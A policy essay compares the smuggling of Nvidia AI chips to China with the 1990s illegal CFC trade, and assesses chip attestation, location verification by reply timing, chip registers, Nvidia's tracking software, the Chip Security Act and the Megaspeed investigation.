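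For the seller, too, checking an order costs little compared with the order's value. In March 2026, US authorities arrested three men, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, on allegations that they conspired to smuggle Nvidia chips to China through false buyers in Thailand. Gerut reports that English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, and that a company's compliance controls stopped both that order and a second attempt, for 500 servers. When Gerut wrote in May, the government had not yet decided on formal charges. If the allegations are true, the men's mistake was trying to buy too much at once, because a company has much more reason to check a $170 million order from a customer it does not know than a garage's order for ten cylinders of refrigerant.

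Buyers who want to train large models can't easily avoid this, since they need thousands of chips in one place. Nvidia's design for large installations uses blocks of 64 DGX B300 servers, or 512 chips. One block draws about 930 kilowatts, before cooling. A courier like the student in Singapore, carrying six chips a trip, would need 86 trips to fill it. For 100,000 chips, the servers alone would draw about 180 megawatts. A site with that much power and cooling is hard to hide, but if it is in China, the government there has no reason to report it.

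Smuggling in small parcels is therefore a slow way to supply a leading developer, but some chips are smuggled in bulk. A trader showed New York Times reporters evidence of a single shipment of more than 2,000 chips, worth $103 million, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. Others said customers often ordered 200 to 300 at a time. Batches of that size are useful on their own, because a company can run finished models on a few servers or rent the servers out. CFCs had no minimum useful quantity, since one cylinder was enough to refill several cars' air conditioners.

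### Enforcement can widen the gap

The price gap for chips has not always been large. The Japan Times (2023) reported that in June 2023, two vendors in Shenzhen offered the A100, an older Nvidia chip, at $20,000, double the usual price. A year later, Chinese data centers were charging less than American ones to rent out banned chips, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. By mid-2025, one Chinese dealer was selling racks of the newer B200 at 50 percent above American prices, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*.

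The gap then grew quickly. Industry sources told Pan and colleagues that the price jumped to $1 million because Chinese demand was strong and a crackdown on smuggling had sharply reduced supply. The Next Web (2026) also names the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder as a cause. The price reached $2 million in September and $3 million in November.

November's rule on remote access seems to have raised prices inside China and lowered them outside it. Sellers outside China began offering thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centers serving Chinese customers, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. The cost of renting a B300 inside China rose by nearly 10 percent in about two weeks, 方 reports, while in the United States it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Two weeks is too short to establish a trend, but smugglers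 now have more chips to buy and a higher price to sell them at.

In the formula, a successful crackdown raises *p*, and the resulting scarcity raises *G*. The crackdown still serves the purpose of the controls, which is to make chips scarce in China. A Chinese company paying $3 million gets less than a fifth of the computing power that an American company gets for the same money. But anyone still willing to smuggle earns more on each server, so enforcers cannot ease off once supply has dropped.

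If fines and seizures were the only penalties, enforcers would now have to catch more than half of all shipments to make smuggling unprofitable, and nothing suggests that they come close. BIS has few people for the job, and Shalev reports that the Commerce Department moved some of its export-control agents onto Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's security detail. The threat of prison matters more to an executive at a server builder, who may lose a career and years of freedom for a share of the margin, than to a vendor in Shenzhen, who has little to fear from an American court. To move large shipments, smugglers must get help from people within reach of the law in the United States or its partner countries, or at least deceive them. Raising *p* for those people probably does more good than raising the fine.

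In the CFC trade, governments could also lower *G* directly. The European Union drew up rules that banned the sale and most uses of CFCs, including gas already in the country, which left a garage with fewer lawful uses for smuggled refrigerant. The United States cannot ban the use of Nvidia chips in China, but the threat of sanctions is a weaker deterrent. Pan and colleagues found that many Chinese companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear American sanctions. Nvidia also refuses to service diverted systems, which should make them worth somewhat less to a buyer.

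### Demand that shrinks and demand that grows

Enforcing the CFC controls became easier over time because the market for CFCs was due to disappear. Demand fell each time a refrigerator or car was scrapped or a mechanic converted one to another refrigerant. Reported world consumption fell by 62 percent between 1997 and 2004, according to figures that Brack and colleagues reproduce.

Old AI chips have not lost their buyers in the same way. Tom's Hardware reports that servers built on the five-year-old A100 roughly tripled in price in China between late 2025 and June 2026, to as much as $82,000, and that some companies were modifying gaming processors to run AI models. Each new generation of chips also creates a new gap between the best chips available and those China can legally buy. President Trump has said that Blackwell chips might be sold to China in two or three years, once something newer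 is out. That would end most Blackwell smuggling, but smugglers would presumably move on to the newer chips.

The gap could close in two other ways. Beijing could let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would give buyers a legal, if weaker, alternative. Or Chinese chips could become good and plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. Domestic chips are the nearest equivalent to the substitute refrigerants that ended the demand for CFCs. But the ozone treaty's members wanted the substitutes to succeed, whereas a Chinese chip good enough to end the smuggling would also defeat much of the purpose of the US controls.

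## Can a chip be traced where a gas could not?

Investigators could sometimes trace a cylinder of CFCs, but not the gas inside it. An AI chip is easier to trace. Every chip has a serial number, and recent ones also contain a secret key that nobody can copy from a label. A computer at a known location can use that key to identify the chip and calculate how far away it could be at most. This works only while the chip is running, so it can't track a chip being shipped to China.

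### Numbers on cylinders

CFC-12 is the same chemical whichever factory makes it. Traders could transfer it between containers, and much of this repackaging was legal. Brack and colleagues describe how importers split large consignments and repackaged the gas for retailers and manufacturers, so even legal trade could obscure who had made it. The containers ranged from 20-tonne tanks to cans of 450 grams or less.

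CFC-12 was also hard to identify by name, because it had at least ten trade names besides its chemical names and registry numbers. The UN Environment Programme kept a database of trade names that covered 894 products in August 2006, but it left out R507, a common refrigerant that does not harm ozone. Labels could also be false for reasons unrelated to customs. Indian officials reported that some Chinese companies labeled blends containing very little CFC-12 as pure CFC-12, which sold for more.

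Many producers numbered their cylinders. In India, cylinder makers stamped a serial number on each one. Quimobásicos, a Mexican producer, stenciled batch and lot numbers on the cylinder and its box, and one Chinese company fitted a tamper-proof cap. Such marks help only while the gas stays in its original cylinder, because the number identifies the cylinder rather than its contents. Forgers can also copy the numbers, and gas passed off as recycled carried no label from its original producer to check.

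Labels worked better where the authorities also controlled the chemical's distribution. In 1997 Japan began color-coding cylinders of methyl bromide, a pesticide that the ozone treaty also covers, by the buyer's permitted use. According to Brack and colleagues, this made misuse easier to prevent and the quantities easier to check.

Another remedy was to replace disposable cylinders with refillable ones. The standard 13.6-kilogram cylinder was disposable, so the seller didn't expect it back. With a refillable cylinder, the customer pays a deposit, and the seller has a reason to record who has the cylinder. A-Gas, a South African producer, ran a system like this. Several countries went further and banned disposable cylinders. A ban helps customs officers because they can recognize an illegal type of cylinder without knowing any chemistry.

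Cost was the main difficulty. A disposable cylinder cost $10 to $12, while a refillable one that held 10 kilograms cost about $60, more than the CFC-12 inside it was worth. The seller could recover that over many refills, but only if the cylinders came back, and shipping empty ones across an ocean is expensive. A representative of Arkema, a chemical company, objected that smugglers would use refillable cylinders and not return them. Brack and colleagues concluded that bans on disposable cylinders made sense where users were close together and transport was good, but not where users were widely scattered.

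### The QR codes that a court struck down

The United States later tried to track containers of HFCs. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut production and consumption of these gases in steps, by issuing fewer allowances over time. The EPA's 2021 rules added two measures against smuggling. Each container would need a QR code linked to a record that sellers had to update as the container changed hands, and companies would have to stop using disposable cylinders.

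Trade groups and companies sued. In June 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down both measures in *Heating, Air Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA*. The EPA had relied on its duty to ensure that production and consumption stayed below the legal cap. The court held that this duty did not give the agency power to regulate containers in these ways, but it left the allowance system in place.

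The court decided the case on the EPA's powers, so the ruling doesn't show whether the codes would have worked. They would probably have made a cylinder without a valid record look suspicious. But a QR code is a printed number that a smuggler can photograph and reprint, and it would still have tracked the cylinder rather than the gas.

### What a secret key adds

A chip's serial number has the same weakness if it is only on a sticker. In the Super Micro case, stickers were allegedly swapped. The secret key is much harder to copy, and using it to prove a chip's identity is called attestation.

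The secret key has a matching public key, which the manufacturer can give to anyone who needs to check the chip. The checker sends the chip a random number. The chip combines the number with its secret key to produce a signature, a string of digits that nobody could produce without the secret key. The checker uses the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine. The secret key never leaves the chip, and a recorded reply can't be reused because the random number is different each time.

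In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that inspectors use serial numbers for a quick first check, then switch on a chip and use attestation to confirm its identity, a test that a dummy server could not pass.

A skilled attacker might extract a key from a chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such hardware does not need to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, the standard used in nuclear inspections. That seems reasonable for chips an inspector can visit, but somebody usually has to examine the hardware to find the evidence.

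A valid signature also shows only which chip responded, not where it is. The same chip would produce an equally valid signature in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen.

### Timing the reply

To learn something about the chip's location, the checker can measure how long the answer takes. This is called delay-based location verification, and it relies on "landmark" servers at known places. A check has four steps:

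1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion uses a simple formula:

*distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2*

The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within

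*200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km*

The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment delays traffic, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Suppose a server in Singapore tests a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometers away. If the cable is 500 kilometers long and the other delays add 2 milliseconds, the reply takes 7 milliseconds and the limit is 700 kilometers. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, which gives the tightest limit.

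Even a loose limit is useful for a hub such as Singapore, which is almost 2,000 kilometers from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A chip in a data center in Hainan could not reply in less than about 19 milliseconds.

| Fastest reply to a server in Singapore | Greatest distance | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 milliseconds | 40 km | Kuala Lumpur, all of China | Singapore, the southern edge of Malaysia, nearby Indonesian islands |
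| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | All of mainland China | Peninsular Malaysia, Jakarta, the southern tip of Vietnam |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Shanghai, Beijing | Shenzhen, and everywhere in the rows above |

The check is therefore better at showing that a chip is outside China than at showing which country it is in. A second server can narrow down the location. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the same chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometers of that city. That rules out Singapore but not the coast of Sumatra across the strait.

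A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply might be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore behind a congested network. The sensible response is to test it again and, if it is still slow, ask the owner for an explanation or send an inspector.

The method is also weaker near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 130 kilometers from China, so a chip's reply would have to reach a server there within 1.3 milliseconds to confirm that the chip was on the Vietnamese side. That may require a landmark server very close to the data center. A location check also cannot detect remote access by a Chinese company.

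### Costs and blind spots

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Spread over only 100,000 chips, the highest estimate for the servers comes to $125 a chip per year, a tiny fraction of the price of a B300. They also rate six ways of checking where chips are, and think the authorities could put all six in place within about a year.

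| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Not invasive | Documents can be false |
| Visiting the site | High | Invasive | Takes a lot of staff and money |
| Fixed cameras at the site | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Someone may stage or fake the video |
| Live video tour that an auditor directs | Medium | Relatively invasive | Someone may stage or fake the video |
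| Asking for random chips back | High | Relatively invasive | Needs trained staff and secure storage abroad |
| Timing the chip's replies | High | Not invasive | Works only on chips that are running and connected |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, not test results. "High" means that a method is difficult to evade, even for a well-funded buyer with links to a state. That seems generous for the timing method. Engineers have shown that the measurement works by building a basic version for Nvidia's H100, but chips held by an adversary are a harder test. Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn that a capable adversary could manipulate the timings, and recommend combining the method with other checks.

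The larger problem is that a chip cannot respond until it is switched on. Smugglers move servers after export but before anyone first switches them on, so the method would not catch them in the act. The diverted Super Micro servers allegedly never went into service at their declared destination, and the lack of a response would not have raised suspicion unless someone expected them to report.

The seller could help by requiring every chip to respond to a landmark server by a deadline, say 60 days after delivery. A buyer with a delayed data center could ask for more time, and an inspector could then visit and switch on a few of the machines. Some chips would still reach China before the deadline, but the buyer would have trouble explaining the missing chips or placing another order.

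### Keeping a register and asking for chips back

Someone can notice that a chip is missing only if they know it should be there. BIS does not have a complete list of the chips each data center should have. Its license applications and export filings show how many chips companies have shipped over time, but not what each data center holds today. Most companies do not have to keep inventory logs for BIS. The exceptions are Data Center Validated End Users, which BIS has approved in advance and which must keep such logs and report twice a year.

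Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chips' serial numbers and owners. If a chip responded from an unexpected place, or two companies reported the same chip, BIS would know where to start investigating. A similar register for CFCs would have been out of date as soon as a mechanic used the gas to refill a car's air conditioner. Chips last for years, so the information stays useful, but only if owners report every resale. Many small resellers handle chips, and covering re-exports would require help from foreign governments.

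With a register, BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and ask to inspect those chips. Under the proposal, owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check it and send it back. The short deadline makes it harder to fetch a chip from China in time, though not impossible, since the flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would also require owners to use an established shipping company, which would make it harder to hide where the chip was sent from.

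A small number of requests can expose a large diversion. Suppose a company should have 1,000 chips but has sent 100 of them to China. If BIS asks for 20 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is about

*1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88*

or 88 percent. If only ten chips are gone, the same 20 requests would find a missing one about 18 percent of the time. BIS would have to recall around 200 chips to raise that to 90 percent, which would be hard to justify without other grounds for suspicion.

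The burden on honest owners may be greater than the proposal suggests. Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to add only a small fraction to the work data centers already do to replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a company with 1,000 chips replaces four or five a year, so 20 return requests would be more than four times its usual number of replacements. The requests would still affect only 2 percent of its chips, and BIS could lend replacements from a reserve.

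Embassies would also need secure storage and people who can recognize a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. It announced the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional install for customers. The software helps data center operators monitor the condition and performance of their chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service was now generally available for free.

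On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), they must use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by BIS. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the change matters to Nvidia's sales partners in Malaysia and Singapore, where the new American rules on remote access also apply.

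The system covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server reports and reply times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the total, since the Commerce Department approved shipments of almost nine times as many chips to Chinese companies alone in the six months to May 2026.

The new requirement should make it harder to use a real cloud business as a cover for smuggling. It will do less to stop shell companies that never claim to be cloud providers. Nvidia also profits from the sales its software is supposed to monitor, so the value of the reports will depend on how thoroughly BIS audits them.

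### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for all advanced chips that leave the United States. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The bill requires location verification that is "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect but does not prescribe a technique, so timing a chip's replies would be one option. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended this to a year.

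The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) carried a report that senators would add the bill to their version of the annual defense bill. On 12 November it was still one of three chip bills being considered for inclusion, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026), and it was not law in early December.

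BIS may be able to require checks without the Act, because it can attach conditions to export licenses. But a clear instruction from Congress would protect the agency from the kind of legal challenge that defeated the EPA's QR code requirement.

Opponents have questioned whether the technology is ready. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account. But Nvidia, the largest chip designer, now demands location checks from some of its own customers, so it is hard to call such checks infeasible.

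The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a compulsory location feature could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

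That reply covers deliberate controls but not mistakes. Faulty verification software could expose every chip that runs it, including chips in American data centers if manufacturers use the same software everywhere. Avellar and Grunewald's design reduces the risk by limiting the verification function's connection to the rest of the chip. Independent security testing before the deadline would be a good use of the extra time in the House draft.

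Privacy depends mostly on what the system collects besides location. If a landmark server shows only that a chip is within 700 kilometers of Singapore, it reveals little about the owner's business. Nvidia would learn much more from detailed reports on how heavily the servers are used, and thieves and foreign intelligence services would value a register of owners and addresses. Foreign customers may also dislike buying equipment that reports to an American company or regulator, and some might choose other suppliers. But honest buyers in Malaysia could gain if reliable checks made American officials more willing to approve sales there.

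The Act would have the least effect on chips already exported, because its requirement applies before a chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad. Manufacturers could offer a software update for some older models, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. A chip in China could also keep working without ever contacting a landmark server, because the checks would not disable it. Old chips still sell well there, and if new ones become riskier to divert, smugglers may switch to older ones that nobody can track.

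## Does it help that so few companies make the chips?

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, and three firms supply the memory. CFC production was concentrated too, and governments eventually ended most of it by paying the last big producers to close. They can't do that with chips, because the United States wants its own companies to have plenty of them. The few chip producers can still help by keeping records and setting conditions for buyers. But they lose much of their control when a buyer resells a chip, and they earn the same whether the chip stays in the United States or ends up in China.

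### How many producers there were, and are

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, five American companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. European producers included ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. A rich country that wanted to end production at home had only a few plants to watch.

By 2000 much of the remaining capacity to make CFCs was in Russia, China and India, and a few European plants still made them for developing countries. Companies had been making CFC-12 since the 1930s, so a new producer did not need advanced technology.

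| Product | Date | Producers |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs in the United States | Late 1980s | Five companies |
| CFCs and halons in Russia | 2000 | Seven enterprises |
| CFCs in India | 2000 | Four companies |
| CFCs and halons in China | June 2007 | Six plants |
| Design of AI chips for general sale | 2026 | Mainly Nvidia, with AMD a distant second |
| Manufacture of those chips | 2026 | TSMC makes nearly all of them |
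| High-bandwidth memory | 2026 | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |

High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but they install most of them in their own data centers, so a smuggler has little chance of buying one.

The three stages of chip production give regulators three sets of records. Each H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so BIS could compare Nvidia's production figures with the memory makers' deliveries and TSMC's output. A large discrepancy would be hard to hide. But these records show only how many chips exist and who bought them first.

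### Buying out the Russian factories

Russia could not get money from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC plants, because the treaty classed it as an industrialized country. The Global Environment Facility began funding phase-outs in former communist countries in 1995. In October 1998, ten donor governments met in Moscow and promised another $19 million to close Russia's CFC and halon factories, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*.

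Most of the money compensated seven enterprises that could together make about 140,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances a year. edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* puts the Global Environment Facility's contribution at $8.5 million. One of the plants, Halogen in Perm, made CFC-11, CFC-12 and a halon, according to a World Bank assessment. The Russian government banned production from 20 December 2000.

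The companies got their compensation only after the World Bank had confirmation that the plants had closed, and the bank was to keep monitoring the sites for five years. edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* adds that Russia had held half of the world's capacity for CFCs and halons in 1998. If the donors paid everything they had promised, the cost per kilogram of annual capacity was

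*($19 million + $8.5 million) / 140 million kg ≈ $0.20*

which matches the figure that the Global Environment Facility gives.

The price was low partly because the factories the donors were buying out had already lost many of their customers, so much of this capacity must have been idle. Reported world production of CFCs was only about 160,000 tonnes in 1997, and China alone had made 44,000 tonnes the year before.

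The closure probably did little to reduce smuggling right away, because China had replaced Russia as the main source by 1997. But it did prevent the idle plants from restarting when CFCs became scarce in developing countries a few years later.

### Buying out the Chinese factories

China's plants were busier and cost more to close. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to end CFC production in stages. That is about $3.40 per kilogram of China's 1996 output, or 17 times the Russian price. But at $2 a kilogram, that output would sell for $88 million, so the payment equaled less than two years of sales.

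On 1 July 2007, China closed five of its last six CFC and halon plants. The sixth kept making CFCs for asthma inhalers, which the treaty allowed as an essential use.

Smuggling continued while the plants were closing. In 2005, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency contacted a trading company in Ningbo that had twice offered them illegal gas. It had changed its name and used up its export license, but its sales manager offered to ship CFC-12 in packaging for HFC-134a, a legal substitute. The manager said the company had done this many times.

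It is harder to say what happened to the illegal supply after 2007. *Future Needs in Ozone Layer Protection* (Miller and Batchelor, 2009) estimates that illegal trade in all ozone-depleting substances in 2007 was 6,900 to 13,700 tonnes, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. But that range is simply 10 to 20 percent of legal consumption, which was 68,700 tonnes, so an estimate made this way falls whenever legal consumption falls, even if smuggling does not.

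Some smugglers moved on to HCFCs, which factories were still producing. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2008 that up to ten ships a day were carrying small loads of illegal HCFCs into southern Europe. In the 2010s, atmospheric measurements pointed to new production of CFC-11 in eastern China. Closing the known plants made CFCs scarce, but it could not stop someone from building a new plant.

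A secret factory for advanced AI chips is much less likely than a secret CFC factory, because it would need machines that only a few companies can build and years of experience in running them.

### Why governments can't buy out the chip makers

The $27.5 million that paid for the Russian closures would buy 50 B300 servers at American prices. Even with unlimited money, though, governments would have no reason to close the chip factories. The CFC treaty was meant to cut off lawful and unlawful buyers alike, so closing plants served its purpose, but closing TSMC's production lines would take chips away from the American companies that the export controls are supposed to keep ahead.

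A smaller cut in production would not help either. Legal buyers would compete for fewer chips, and smugglers who can resell a server for five times its price could outbid many of them.

Nvidia can use its position differently, by setting conditions for buying its chips. It already requires some foreign cloud companies to run its location software, and it says it will continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are where they should be. Nvidia can impose these conditions on many companies quickly because it already does business with them, whereas BIS would need a long time to find and instruct each one. Martin gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and set up a hub in Malaysia this year.

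Nvidia can enforce such a condition mainly by refusing to sell to anyone who breaks it. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but it means little to a shell company that plans to place one large order and disappear.

### What happens after the first sale

CFC producers also lost sight of their product quickly. *Unfinished Business* (Clark and Newman, 2001) describes a plant in the Netherlands, one of the largest CFC producers left in Europe at the time. It sold about 80 percent of its output to local brokers, supposedly for shipment to developing countries. An inspector who measured everything leaving the plant still would not have known where the brokers' share went.

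Nvidia has had a similar problem with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled some of them to China. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations interview with the policy researcher Chris McGuire, names Aivres as one possible supplier. Aivres is an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. BIS restricts sales to Inspur, but McGuire says companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a license because it is in the United States.

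A private no-sell list therefore has limited reach. Nvidia could require server builders and resellers to refuse the same buyers, but it would have to trust them to do so. BIS can put a company on its public Entity List, which requires every seller to get a license before supplying it with controlled goods. If Nvidia tells BIS when it drops a customer, and why, BIS can decide whether other sellers should have to stop too.

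Huang has blamed the long chain of sales for the smuggling. When Senator Andy Kim asked him about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said it was hard to know the end users because "they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). That is true, but Nvidia chooses which companies may sell and rent out its products, and it can make them answer questions about their own customers.

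### Who loses money when goods are smuggled

DuPont and other chemical companies had invested heavily in substitutes for CFCs, and smuggled CFCs made those substitutes harder to sell. So American producers pressed the government to act against the black market.

Some smugglers competed even more directly with the manufacturers. The Environmental Investigation Agency describes imported cylinders of CFC-12 labeled as HFC-134a, which dealers sold for $90 each when a cylinder of CFC-12 cost $40. Each sale took a customer from the real manufacturers, who might also be blamed if the gas damaged the customer's equipment. In February 2000, Malaysian customs seized counterfeit CFCs from China that carried the brand name of a major American producer.

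Companies that still made CFCs had less reason to care where their gas ended up, because brokers paid them as much for a diverted tonne as for a lawful one. Clark and Newman describe some European producers as "laissez faire" about this.

Nvidia's financial incentives are closer to the Dutch plant's than to DuPont's. It gets paid when it sells a chip, and it keeps the money even if someone later takes the chip to China. Diverted chips may even benefit Nvidia slightly in the long term, because Chinese programmers who use them keep writing software for its products.

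Penalties change the calculation, but perhaps not by enough. Suppose a chip maker keeps 70 cents of every dollar as gross margin and faces a fine of twice the sale price if the authorities prove that it knowingly sold to a smuggler. On money alone, the sale pays if the chance of being fined is below

*0.70 / 2 = 35 percent*

For most doubtful orders, the chance is probably much lower than that. But when chips are scarce and another customer would pay the same price, turning away a suspicious buyer costs the maker almost nothing, so even a small risk of a fine is a good reason to refuse. A chip maker gains most from a doubtful order when it has more chips than buyers.

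A chipmaker that violates export controls could also lose more than the fine. BIS can refuse licenses for its lawful exports, and Congress can pass stricter rules for the whole industry. For a company as large as Nvidia, those are bigger threats than a penalty on one order.

The companies that lose sales to chip smugglers are mostly Chinese. A business that buys a smuggled B300 server has less need for one from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. So Beijing has a reason to stop the smuggling to protect its own industry, much as Washington did when DuPont complained about smuggled CFCs. Beijing has restricted imports of the H200, but vendors in Shenzhen still offer banned Blackwell servers, which suggests that it is not trying very hard to keep those out.

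### Chinese chips as a second source

The phase-out of CFCs had to cover every country that made them, or buyers could have changed suppliers. The American chip controls already face that problem. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though its output has probably grown since. In the six months to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved more than 800,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, many of them more powerful than Huawei's.

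Chinese chips could replace some of the smuggled supply, but probably not all of it soon. Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with less advanced equipment than TSMC, and Chinese companies also struggle to get enough high-bandwidth memory.

Having few suppliers helps the United States more here, because it wants to stop these sales completely. It can try to stop Chinese designers from using the best factories and Chinese factories from buying the best machines. McGuire says the November 2026 rule restored restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC or Samsung. Congress is also considering the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of a whole class of machines that the Dutch company ASML makes to print circuit patterns onto silicon. McGuire calls them the most sophisticated chipmaking tools China can still buy.

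Front companies can get past a manufacturer too. In 2024, researchers who took apart a Huawei AI chip found a component made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC then cut off a Chinese customer that had ordered a matching design. Only TSMC needed to check that order, and it still did not discover the real buyer in time.

Huang has long argued that tight restrictions will push China to develop its own chips, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026) recounts. The argument suits Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, but it may still be correct. Stopping smuggling would have the same effect, since Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips have more reason to buy Huawei's.

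### The dispute over Nvidia's checks

Much of the argument about whether Nvidia looks closely enough at its buyers concerns Megaspeed. In October 2023 the Commerce Department announced its license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Three weeks later, a holding company owned by an executive named Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a new company in Singapore. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

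Megaspeed then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Sellers could supply it without a license because it was a Singapore company on paper. Renting the chips to Alibaba was not in itself illegal at the time. But the sales would have needed a license if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, and moving the chips to China would have been diversion.

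The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American officials inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean law enforcement. The Council on Foreign Relations says that Nvidia was still publicly defending Megaspeed's business as routine when it put the company on the no-sell list, and that Nvidia later gave the Commerce Department an incomplete account of its sales. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

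Having few chipmakers helps control supply at the source, but it doesn't stop diversion after sale. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips sold worldwide, and TSMC manufactures most of them, so regulators can focus on a small number of companies. CFC production was more dispersed, but closing factories still helped reduce smuggling. Russia, a major source of illegal CFCs in the 1990s, shut its remaining plants in 2000 with international funding. The same approach is less useful for AI chips because their production is legal and continues for permitted buyers. Smugglers can obtain chips through resellers and shell companies, so enforcement also depends on tracking chips after they leave the manufacturer.

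On 17 November, in a letter organized by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate Nvidia itself. According to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), they wanted to know whether the company had kept selling to customers or middlemen after seeing evidence that chips were being diverted, or had "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations". The signers included a former inspector general of the CIA and McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the Biden administration.

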